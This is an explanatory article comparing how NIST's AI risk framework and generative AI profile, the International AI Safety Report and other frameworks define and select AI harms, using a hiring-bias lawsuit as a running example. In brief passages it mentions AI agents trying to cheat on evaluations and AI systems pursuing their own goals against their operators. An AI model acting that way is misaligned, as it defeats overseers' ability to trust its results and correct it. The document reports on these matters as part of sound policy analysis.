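# Which Harms Count in AI Risk Frameworks and Harm Taxonomies

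## What AI risk frameworks are and how they define harm

An AI risk framework is a document that sets out which risks from artificial intelligence an organisation should manage, and how. Most frameworks contain or draw on a list of harms, such as discrimination, false information, lost jobs, help for people who want to build weapons, and AI systems that nobody can stop. Governments, expert panels and AI companies have published many such documents since 2023. Their lists overlap but do not match, which matters because a company that follows a framework will look for the harms on its list and may never look for the others.

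For example, an American job applicant named Derek Mobley alleged in a lawsuit that employers using screening tools from the software company Workday had rejected him for more than 100 positions, HR Dive reported. In May 2025 a federal court let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday replies that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. In March 2027 the judge will hear Workday's request to break up the group. The judge has not ruled on whether the software discriminated.

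The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the kind of harm that Mobley alleges a hiring tool caused. Its general framework for managing AI risk, *AI RMF 1.0*, includes fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the traits of any trustworthy AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has no entry for this harm. A footnote explains that the first edition, in 2025, dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, and that the new edition has a narrower scope. The new edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader social concerns to other bodies. It does not suggest that bias had become rarer or milder since the first edition.

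### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage to a person, a group, an organisation, society or the environment. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard in their glossary as any event or activity that could cause harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. NIST defines risk in much the same way, though it allows that an AI system's consequences can be good as well as bad.

Suppose an employer starts using a model that has learned from past hires to prefer recent graduates. Using the model is the hazard. The harm occurs when a well-qualified 58-year-old is denied an interview as a result. If 2,000 people over 40 apply in a year and the model wrongly rejects 3% of them, the employer can expect about 60 such cases. The risk combines that likelihood with how severely a lost interview affects each person, and it exists as soon as the employer starts using the model, before anyone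 applies. A harm taxonomy sorts harms or risks into named categories, and these cases would probably fall under discrimination. A risk framework adds instructions, such as comparing rejection rates by age before using the model and naming the manager who decides what to do if they differ.

The published lists are looser than this. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement usually called the generative AI profile, has twelve entries. NIST names some for an outcome ("Environmental Impacts"), some for the thing harmed ("Intellectual Property"), and some for a source from which harm can arise ("Value Chain and Component Integration"). Comparing two documents by counting their entries can therefore be misleading.

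Harm also implies a comparison, because a harmed person is worse off than they would otherwise have been. In another footnote, NIST acknowledges that people disagree about the right baseline when the complaint is a disparity between groups, so it favours examples in which a person is worse off than they would be with no AI system. That test is hard to apply to hiring, because recruiters were turning away older applicants long before they used software. According to Workday's lawyers, as reported by Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the software may have added little to what applicants already faced. Someone whose baseline is fair treatment rather than existing treatment would still object to a tool that copies an old prejudice. The same problem arises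 in debates about weapons and cyberattacks, where people discuss marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do without it.

### The main documents

NIST is a standards agency within the US Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate AI companies. It released its framework in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, and the generative AI profile in July 2024. Both are voluntary. NIST is revising the framework, and its *Executive Summary* (2023) carries a notice that the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Readers may find these documents listed under "superintelligence" instead of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September 2026 executive order told federal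 agencies to make that replacement. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) now has the new term as its title but still lists the framework under its old name.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The report informs policymakers, but it is not binding and makes no specific policy recommendations.

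Independent experts convened by the European Commission wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which was published in July 2025. The code is meant for companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task) in the EU. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own safety frameworks. Each describes the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to legally require some of the practices.

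### Four choices behind every list

Anyone who drafts a list of AI harms has to decide whether to assess a model (the trained program itself), a product (what a company builds around the model and a customer then configures), or society, where many products act together. Workday says that two different companies built its three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Tests of a model alone could miss a bias that enters through an employer's settings. Other harms do not show up in any single product. NIST gives the example of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm and so make the same mistakes. If one employer mistakenly rejects an applicant, the applicant misses out on one job, but the same mistake at every large employer in an industry could end a career.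 Developers' frameworks mostly assess models, so they favour abilities a company can test for before release and give little space to effects on employment, which no test of one model can measure.

Drafters also have to decide what evidence a risk needs before they include it, and two of the documents use nearly opposite standards. NIST's generative AI profile covers risks that already had empirical evidence behind them and sets aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, concentrates on areas where scientific understanding is thinnest. For risks that have yet to materialise, it accepts modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. It justifies this with what it calls the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof may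 leave society exposed to serious damage. NIST's standard keeps out guesswork, but it will recognise a harm too late if the first instance is a catastrophe. The Safety Report's standard can identify such a harm in time, but it gives familiar, well-documented harms a weaker claim to space. The report does still cover AI-generated scams and cyberattacks, for which the evidence is now solid.

How a framework groups harms affects who appears responsible for them. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. NIST prefers a flat list but offers a similar three-way grouping as an option, borrowed in part from an earlier version of the Safety Report. Under that option, harmful bias counts as a technical failure, and data privacy appears in all three groups. The hiring example could also fit any of the three groups. It is a malfunction if the model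 has learned the wrong pattern, malicious use if an employer sets the tool to exclude older people on purpose, and a systemic risk if one flawed tool spreads through a whole industry. The developer appears responsible in the first case, the employer in the second, and nobody in particular in the third.

The phrase "systemic risk" has two established meanings. In the Safety Report, it refers to harm from AI's wide use across society, such as disruption of the labour market. In EU law, it refers to large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A single powerful model's help with a biological weapon would fit the EU's meaning, but the Safety Report classes it as malicious use.

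Frameworks differ most in what follows from listing a harm. The Safety Report reviews the evidence on each harm it lists but creates no duty for anyone. NIST's profile suggests actions for each harm and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, though it advises stopping development or deployment where the risk is unacceptable. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU code commits to assessing and reducing the risks that the code requires it to consider. A developer's framework usually sets a capability threshold for each listed ability, which is a level of performance at which the company has promised extra safeguards. Drafters can easily add items to a list that obliges nobody. When an entry means months of testing or a delayed release, they have good reason to keep the list short, and companies have good reason to dispute each entry. A short list in a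 binding document is therefore weak evidence that its drafters thought the missing harms were unimportant.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Much of the disagreement over these choices follows a division between two research communities. One, usually called AI ethics, tends to study systems already in use and the people they affect. In *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to about 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Work of this kind stresses discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and the power of the companies that build AI.

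AI safety researchers tend to ask what could go wrong as systems become more capable. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its designers rewarded it for cleaning but forgot to penalize it for breaking things. Safety researchers worry that the same kind of error in a far more powerful system could cause irreversible damage. They stress loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons or cyberattacks.

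AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree partly about evidence and partly about which harms deserve attention. Many ethics researchers argue that talk of future catastrophe draws money and regulators away from people whom AI is harming today, and that it flatters companies by making their products sound powerful. Many safety researchers answer that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves effort now, and that nobody can wait for data on a disaster that would happen only once. Each group can follow its own standards when it publishes separately, but in a shared document they have to negotiate a single scope, standard of evidence and order of chapters. The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park emphasised misuse, control and cybersecurity at the frontier, but also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by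 Bengio and colleagues, covers only the first group of concerns and refers readers to a United Nations scientific panel, among others, for the second.

Many contributors to these documents belong to neither community, or to both. NIST's staff specialise in measurement and standards. They took comments on two drafts of the framework and held three workshops before releasing it. The Safety Report's senior advisers include Daron Acemoglu, an economist, and John McDermid, who works on the engineering of safety-critical systems. Government nominees, companies and civil society groups also reviewed the report.

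Two early academic taxonomies show how differently researchers could divide the same ground. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in 2021. They described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards such as privacy leaks; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and harms to jobs, access and the environment. Renee Shelby and colleagues took another route in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They reviewed 172 publications and sorted harms by what people suffer:

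- representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes
- allocative harms, in which people lose out on jobs, loans or other opportunities
- quality-of-service harms, in which a system works worse for some groups
- interpersonal harms, such as harassment or loss of privacy
- social system harms, such as damage to public debate or the environment

Mobley's complaint would count as discrimination under the first scheme and as an allocative harm under the second. Neither scheme has a heading for loss of control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the 2021 taxonomy, and Shalaleh Rismani, a co-author of the 2023 one, both later helped write the 2026 Safety Report.

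## NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

Unlike those two taxonomies, NIST's general framework has no list of harms. It describes who or what an AI system can harm and which traits make a system trustworthy, but leaves each organisation to identify the harms its own system could cause. The later generative AI profile contains a list, and NIST stated how it chose the entries.

### How the 2023 framework sorts harms

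NIST divides harms into those suffered by people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people covers individuals, groups and whole societies. Individuals may lose rights, safety or economic opportunity, groups may face discrimination, and societies may be harmed when, for example, AI damages democratic participation or access to education. Organisations can suffer disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money or a damaged reputation. NIST uses "ecosystem" for any set of interdependent parts, including the global financial system and supply chains as well as natural resources and the planet.

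NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: it should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, which includes managing harmful bias.

NIST leaves each organisation to work out how the three kinds of harm combine with the seven traits, which makes 21 combinations. Suppose a state agency uses a model to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. If the model is unreliable, the agency stops payments to honest claimants, some of whom then miss their rent. If it is unfair, those mistakes fall more often on one ethnic group. A security failure could expose claimants' bank details, and the agency could lose money and public trust. If nobody can explain the model's output, a claimant has no good way to show that it is wrong.

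NIST's instructions fall under four headings. Under "govern", an organisation writes its policies and decides who is responsible for AI risk. Under "map", it describes where it will use the system and identifies what could go wrong. It then tests for those problems ("measure") and decides which to treat first, and how ("manage"). In effect the organisation writes its own list of harms during the mapping step, so the quality of the list depends on the people who draw it up.

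Letting organisations identify harms themselves suits a framework that NIST meant to be "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Any list that served both a hospital and a car maker would have been very long or very vague. The drawback is that an organisation can easily leave out harms it does not notice or pay for. An employer has a strong reason to look for a data breach, but much less reason to ask whether its competitors have all bought the same screening model.

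Of bias, misinformation, lost jobs, misuse and loss of control, only bias has its own trait in this scheme. The framework briefly mentions misuse in its discussion of resilience. A user could count lost jobs as damage to economic opportunity, misinformation as damage to democratic participation, and loss of control as a failure of safety, but the framework doesn't require this.

NIST also doesn't specify how much risk is too much. In *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, recommended that federal agencies set their risk tolerance so that no use of AI violates civil rights. Without such a limit, the benefits agency could follow every step of the framework, find that its model wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, and decide that the disparity is acceptable.

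NIST sets one limit of its own in the framework. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. The phrase about catastrophic risks is most of what the final text kept from a long argument over the drafts.

### What commenters wanted, and what changed

NIST asked the public for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and issued full drafts in March and August 2022, according to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021). NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists many commenters, including Accenture, BlackBerry, the American Civil Liberties Union and a property insurers' association.

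Several of the first respondents asked NIST to cover disasters. Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, wrote that AI's "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" effects were among the hardest to manage, and he wanted the framework to tackle "catastrophic or even existential risks to society". In a fuller version of the same comment, the Future of Life Institute quoted guidance in which the White House budget office had already warned federal agencies that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might diverge from what people intended. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked for attention to unlikely but severe risks. Researchers at UC Berkeley also wanted the framework to cover global catastrophic risks, whether from accidents, misuse or unintended effects. They added that an organisation that assesses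 only the uses its designers intended will miss important risks.

NIST's December 2021 concept paper used Brown's language almost word for word. It kept the phrase about long-term, low-probability, systemic and high-impact effects but changed "catastrophic or even existential risks" to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks". NIST also told readers to consider the combined risk of many unlikely disasters and the need to keep increasingly powerful systems aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend.

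The March 2022 draft no longer contained the passage. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2022) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, asked NIST to restore it. They argued that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves significant attention because so much is at stake, and that NIST already accepted this elsewhere, since its guide to assessing information security risks includes a "catastrophic" impact level. They also asked NIST to add a characteristic covering misuse and abuse, such as someone using a drug-discovery system to find new toxins. The Future of Life Institute likewise hoped the final document would emphasise unlikely, long-term, high-impact outcomes.

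In the August draft, NIST offered something close to a compromise, writing that risks differ in how soon they arise, how probable they are, how far they spread and how great their impact is. The Federation of American Scientists praised the line, which remains in the final text. It uses much of Brown's vocabulary but only acknowledges that risks vary. The concept paper had advised companies to add up small chances of disaster and think about alignment. The final version instead tells them to stop if they find a catastrophic risk, but gives little guidance on how to look for one.

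Civil rights groups, by contrast, were commenting on a framework that already included discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2022) welcomed the second draft's wider range of harms, including risks to racial equity, and asked for meaningful accountability. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU 2022) went further in its comment on the same draft. It objected that NIST gave the people affected by AI a merely "consultative" role, and wanted them among the main decision-makers. It also asked for more guidance on whether to build a system at all, including whether something other than AI would do the job.

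The ACLU also doubted that explanations protect people very much, because the organisation that deploys a system usually writes the explanation too and can slant it in its own favour. The ACLU therefore wanted people to be able to opt out without penalty, correct wrong information and contest decisions. In the benefits example, a claimant who is told clearly why the model stopped a payment still goes without the money unless somebody has the power to reverse the decision.

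Industry comments dealt more with procedure than with missing harms. BSA, a trade group for software companies, wanted the framework to be firmer in places and asked NIST to make clear that senior executives should help approve AI policies and decide whether high-risk systems go ahead. The Information Technology Industry Council was pleased with the direction of the second draft and noted that NIST had adopted some of its earlier suggestions. Amazon Web Services proposed wording changes and gave a reason for each.

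The table compares some of these requests with the final text. A match does not prove that a particular comment caused the change.

| Request | Commenter | Text of January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the passage on catastrophic risk | Schuett and Anderljung | Not restored, but organisations should stop work where catastrophic risks are present |
| Add a characteristic for misuse and abuse | Schuett and Anderljung | No new characteristic; the words "abuse or misuse" appear under resilience |
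| Add a principle on alignment with human values and intentions | Schuett and Anderljung | Not among the seven characteristics |
| Make clear that "harm to a system" means more than harm to the AI system | Schuett and Anderljung | The heading is now "harm to an ecosystem" |
| Make affected communities decision-makers | ACLU | They inform the framework's primary audience |
| Pair explanations with ways to contest decisions | ACLU | Organisations should let people report problems and appeal outcomes, but contestability is not a characteristic |
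| Give guidance on whether to build at all | ACLU | Organisations should make a go/no-go decision and consider non-AI alternatives |
| Give executives a role in go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems | BSA | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |

On the whole, NIST was more willing to adjust procedures and headings than to name new dangers. Most commenters seem to have found the result acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, whose words NIST had borrowed and then cut, called the framework "a global public good" in its *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST’s AI RMF* (2023). The privacy group EPIC was less enthusiastic, but its *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) acknowledged that the guidance would improve practice at most businesses.

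### The twelve risks in the generative AI profile

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required NIST to supplement the framework with a companion document on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. NIST calls the document a profile because it applies the general framework to one technology. Unlike the general framework, the profile names the risks. The last column of the table shows how NIST regroups them in a footnote.

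| Risk | What it covers | Group in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to information or design abilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| 2. Confabulation | False content that a system presents confidently | Technical |
| 3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime, hateful or stereotyping material | Technical |
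| 4. Data Privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal information | All three |
| 5. Environmental Impacts | Heavy use of computing power and resulting damage to ecosystems | Societal |
| 6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Amplified prejudice, worse performance for some groups or languages, outputs that are too alike | Technical |
| 7. Human-AI Configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement, treating a system as human, unwarranted distrust | Misuse |
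| 8. Information Integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
| 9. Information Security | AI-assisted hacking, attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| 10. Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| 11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent | Misuse |
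| 12. Value Chain and Component Integration | Untraceable or badly checked data and components from suppliers | Technical |

The profile lists its risks alphabetically, which puts weapons ("CBRN") first and suppliers ("value chain") last. The order therefore doesn't mean that NIST considers environmental harm more important than bias, or emotional attachment to chatbots more important than hacking. NIST suggests that organisations allocate resources according to how severe and how likely each harm is in their own setting.

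Some entries cover more than their names suggest. Under Human-AI Configuration, NIST includes experts who distrust a useful system without good reason as well as people who trust AI too much, so a doctor's refusal to use AI can count as a harm. The privacy entry includes facts that a model infers by combining scattered information. Even a wrong inference can hurt someone, for instance if a model concludes that a healthy job applicant has a serious illness. For intimate images and child abuse material, NIST also counts an indirect harm, because synthetic pictures that show no real child still divert investigators from finding real victims.

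The supply chain entry explains how one mistake can spread. A company that builds a product on someone else's model inherits training data too large for any person to check. Because foundation models are hard to train, many products reuse the same few models. Schuett and Anderljung had raised almost the same point in 2022, when they asked NIST to name systemic risks from foundation models, whose flaws can pass into many applications. The profile came closer to meeting their request than the framework had.

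In its generative AI profile, NIST links each risk to the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, but these links only partly distinguish the risks. NIST links weapons information, privacy leaks and carbon emissions to the characteristic "safe", but links harmful bias to fairness and reliability instead. It links Human-AI Configuration to six of the seven characteristics.

The list of risks in NIST's generative AI profile has no entry for job losses. The profile mentions labour markets only as an example of an effect that no single system causes, with a short footnote on the research.

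### How NIST chose the twelve

NIST included only risks that were unique to generative AI or made worse by it, and that had "an existing empirical evidence base". The second requirement excludes speculative risks from future systems.

The second test does not require proof that the harm has happened on any scale. NIST seems to count a risk as having an evidence base if researchers have studied it in existing systems. Weapons and environmental damage both qualified. NIST's discussion of weapons opens with what generative AI may do "in the future", and the studies it cites had found that models added little to an ordinary web search. For environmental damage, NIST cites an estimate that training a single language model emits about as much carbon as 300 return flights across the United States, but then says that there is no agreed method for making such estimates.

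Read that way, the test concerns whether anyone has yet been able to study a danger. It favours harms that researchers can study with existing models over harms that depend on abilities no model yet has, even when there are good reasons to expect them. NIST plainly saw the test as temporary, since it promised to add risks as evidence appeared, but the July 2024 list has not changed in more than two years.

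A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, faced this test. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) asked for a separate category for misalignment, which it defined as an AI system's goals or behaviour departing from human values, intentions or expectations. NIST did not add one, perhaps partly because the definition was so broad. It covers both a chatbot that invents a legal citation, for which NIST already had an entry, and a far more capable system that pursues its own goals against its operators, which NIST would probably have called speculative in 2024. A narrower category, limited to behaviour that researchers had already observed in tests, would have been harder to exclude. NIST's own staff have since studied such behaviour, and a March 2026 presentation reported that NIST had published work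 on how AI agents try to cheat on standard evaluations (NIST, 2026).

NIST also limited its advice to organisations by drawing on an open working group whose remit covered four matters: governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. NIST says its suggested actions mainly address those four, which suit some of the listed risks much better than others. A company can test a model for leaked personal data before release, but it can learn very little from a pre-release test about whether users will come to depend on the model emotionally.

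The twelve risks do not fit neatly into the footnote's grouping by cause, which NIST borrowed in part from the Safety Report. The footnote places Human-AI Configuration under misuse, although someone who trusts a chatbot too much, or falls in love with one, is not misusing it in the ordinary sense. It also places Information Integrity there, though NIST's description of that risk includes falsehoods that people spread by accident. A company that assigned every risk in the group to its misuse team would make security staff responsible for users' emotional attachment to chatbots.

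NIST's choices matter even though its guidance is voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's advice to clients, observes that many authorities cite NIST's guidance as a preferred approach and that following it is evidence of a company's efforts to reduce risk. A company that expects to defend itself in court therefore has a practical reason to work through the profile's twelve risks, but a weaker reason to consider others.

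### From the April draft to the final list

NIST published a draft of the profile in April 2024 and the final version in July. Most of the draft category names reported in BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* reappear in the final version. The main change was to split the draft's "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" entry, which covered hate speech, stereotypes, and poor performance for some groups and languages. NIST moved the hateful content into the entry on dangerous and violent material and renamed the rest "Harmful Bias or Homogenization".

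This gave bias a clearer entry, about how a system treats different people. It also moved bias from next to last on the list to sixth, but only because the list is alphabetical and the entry's name now starts with H instead of T. A reader who compared the two versions without knowing the list was alphabetical might have thought that NIST had changed its priorities.

NIST also widened the first entry, from "CBRN Information" to "CBRN Information or Capabilities", so that it covers help with designing a weapon as well as facts about one. By its own counts, it cut the suggested actions from more than 400 to just over 200. It missed at least one correction, in the regrouping footnote, which still uses the April name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations". That leaves some doubt about whether NIST meant hateful content to count as a technical failure or forgot to reconsider the grouping after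 changing the entry.

Some commenters objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" make a program sound like a person. NIST agreed that this was a problem, since treating AI systems as human is one of the twelve risks. Its preferred term, "confabulation", is not an obvious improvement, because doctors use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events.

### The White House instruction and the unfinished revision

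The Trump administration revoked the Biden order that had called for the profile, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise the framework itself by removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the text reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, this instruction comes under a heading about free speech and American values. The administration argues there that government policy must not interfere with free expression, and that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". On this view, even voluntary federal guidance about misinformation puts pressure on companies to suppress lawful opinions.

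Under the same part of the plan, the government is to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and NIST is to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The administration evidently thinks that an AI system can harm people by giving them a slanted picture of the world, but it disagrees with the framework's supporters about who is likely to slant it.

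Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, rejected the instruction. Andrews reports in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* that Jain saw "no reason to weaken" the framework by cutting references to real risks, and said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". The US Chamber of Commerce and BSA welcomed the plan, but neither defended the deletions in the reactions Andrews reports. The Chamber praised the plan's approach to conflicting state laws and energy permits, and BSA was glad that NIST would keep its role in setting standards.

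How much NIST will have to remove depends on how broadly it interprets the word "references". The clearest target in the 2023 framework is a passage asking organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risk. If NIST reads the instruction narrowly, it could delete that passage and leave the fairness characteristic alone. A broader reading could also require changes to that characteristic and to the framework's references to the environment and the planet.

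The plan names only the framework, so it is unclear whether the instruction also covers the profile. If NIST applies it to the profile, three of the twelve entries could be affected: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The information integrity entry uses the word "misinformation", but the environmental entry discusses energy and carbon emissions without using the phrase "climate change", so a literal edit would hardly change it.

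NIST has said little about which reading it prefers. Its March 2026 presentation repeats the instruction and lists a revised framework as future work. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* carries a notice that the revision is under way. NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026, so organisations that use the framework are still working from the 2023 text.

NIST has kept adding to its guidance. The March presentation describes tests that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran with other agencies to check leading models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. In April 2026 NIST proposed a new profile for operators of critical infrastructure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on incidents that covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. EPIC (2026)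 joined 17 other organisations in March to urge NIST to write civil rights principles into its draft guidance on testing language models, with particular attention to areas such as housing and lending.

The "SI" in the title of that workshop report stands for "super intelligence". The executive order of September 2026 applies the new term to future documents but not to earlier ones, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The framework and the profile therefore keep their names, while newer publications use the new term. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a November draft, Hamin and colleagues (2026) refer to attacks on "SI systems", although the draft continues a series that NIST had numbered under "AI". The order does not change which technologies federal law covers. The revised framework will probably use the new term when it appears.

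## The International AI Safety Report and its narrower 2026 scope

NIST wrote its list of twelve risks for organisations that build or use AI. The *International AI Safety Report* is written for governments that have to decide how to respond to dangers nobody can yet measure well. Its list began with thirteen risks and now has eight.

An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, six months after governments commissioned the work at Bletchley Park. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published the second in February 2026. All three cover only general-purpose AI, which already limited their coverage of discrimination. For example, the programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested fall outside this scope because they did only one task.

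### Three categories of risk

Every edition sorts risks by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, someone intends harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice to trick a family into sending money. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves unexpectedly although nobody meant any harm, as when a chatbot gives a patient false medical advice. Systemic risks, in the Safety Report's sense, come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy. If thousands of companies stop hiring junior writers because AI drafts are good enough, many people may lose work even though the technology worked as intended and nobody misused it.

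The scheme separates malicious use from malfunctions by intent but identifies systemic risks by scale, so one harm can easily belong to two categories. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and do not cover everything.

The 2026 edition puts manipulation, for example, under malicious use. Suppose an AI companion flatters a lonely man and gradually convinces him that his sister is stealing from him. If a fraudster set up the companion to isolate him before asking for money, this is plainly malicious use. But there may be no fraudster, only a company that trained the companion to keep people talking, which it does by agreeing with them. The manipulation section mentions unintended effects of this kind but refers readers to the entry on human autonomy, which the report classes as a systemic risk.

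The man could have had the same conversations in both cases. The category depends on the purposes of people he has never met, so a researcher with only the transcripts could not tell which one applied. The category also affects the remedy. Closing the fraudster's account might solve the first problem, but the second would continue until the company changed what it rewards the model for doing.

Privacy was even harder to classify. The 2025 report called it a systemic risk, but its examples included models that accidentally leak training data, which is a malfunction, and people who use AI to infer sensitive facts about someone, which is malicious use. NIST, which borrowed the scheme, put privacy in all three categories: systemic risk, malfunction and malicious use. The category mattered more in 2026, when most of the risks dropped from the report were ones it had classed as systemic.

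### How the list changed

The table follows each entry in the risk chapter through the three versions.

| Category | 2024 interim report | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Renamed |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Widened beyond public opinion |
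| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Renamed |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Made more specific in 2025 |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Renamed |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | None | Dropped |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Kept |
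| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Kept |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI research and development divide | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | None | Dropped |
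| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | None | None | Risks to human autonomy | Added |

The 2026 report keeps all four kinds of malicious use. It drops one of the three malfunctions and five of the six systemic risks, and adds one new systemic risk. It does not merge any entries. Its footnote on the narrower scope lists only four of the six dropped subjects, leaving out market concentration and the research divide (the concentration of AI development in a few countries).

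Some of the omitted subjects still appear elsewhere in the 2026 edition. In the chapter on capabilities, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which experts' median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The 2025 edition treated rising energy use as a harm in its own right, but here they discuss it because a power shortage might slow AI development, and they conclude that it probably won't before the end of the decade. The 2026 edition also has no entry on bias, but its section on criminal content explains that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women and girls.

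The 2026 report also moved its discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from the risk chapter to the chapter on managing risks. The 2025 edition had already described open release as a factor that affects many risks.

The shorter list of risks mostly made the report shorter, rather than giving each remaining risk more room. The risk chapter went from about 95 pages in 2025 to about 50 in 2026. Manipulation gained a couple of pages, while loss of control went from about ten to eight and the labour market from about nine to five. These counts are only a rough guide because the two editions have different layouts. The environment had the longest entry in the 2025 risk chapter, at about eleven pages.

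### The evidence dilemma

The official justification for the new scope begins with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long for proof. In 2025, Bengio linked the danger of waiting to the speed of progress, because a sudden jump in capabilities might leave governments unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

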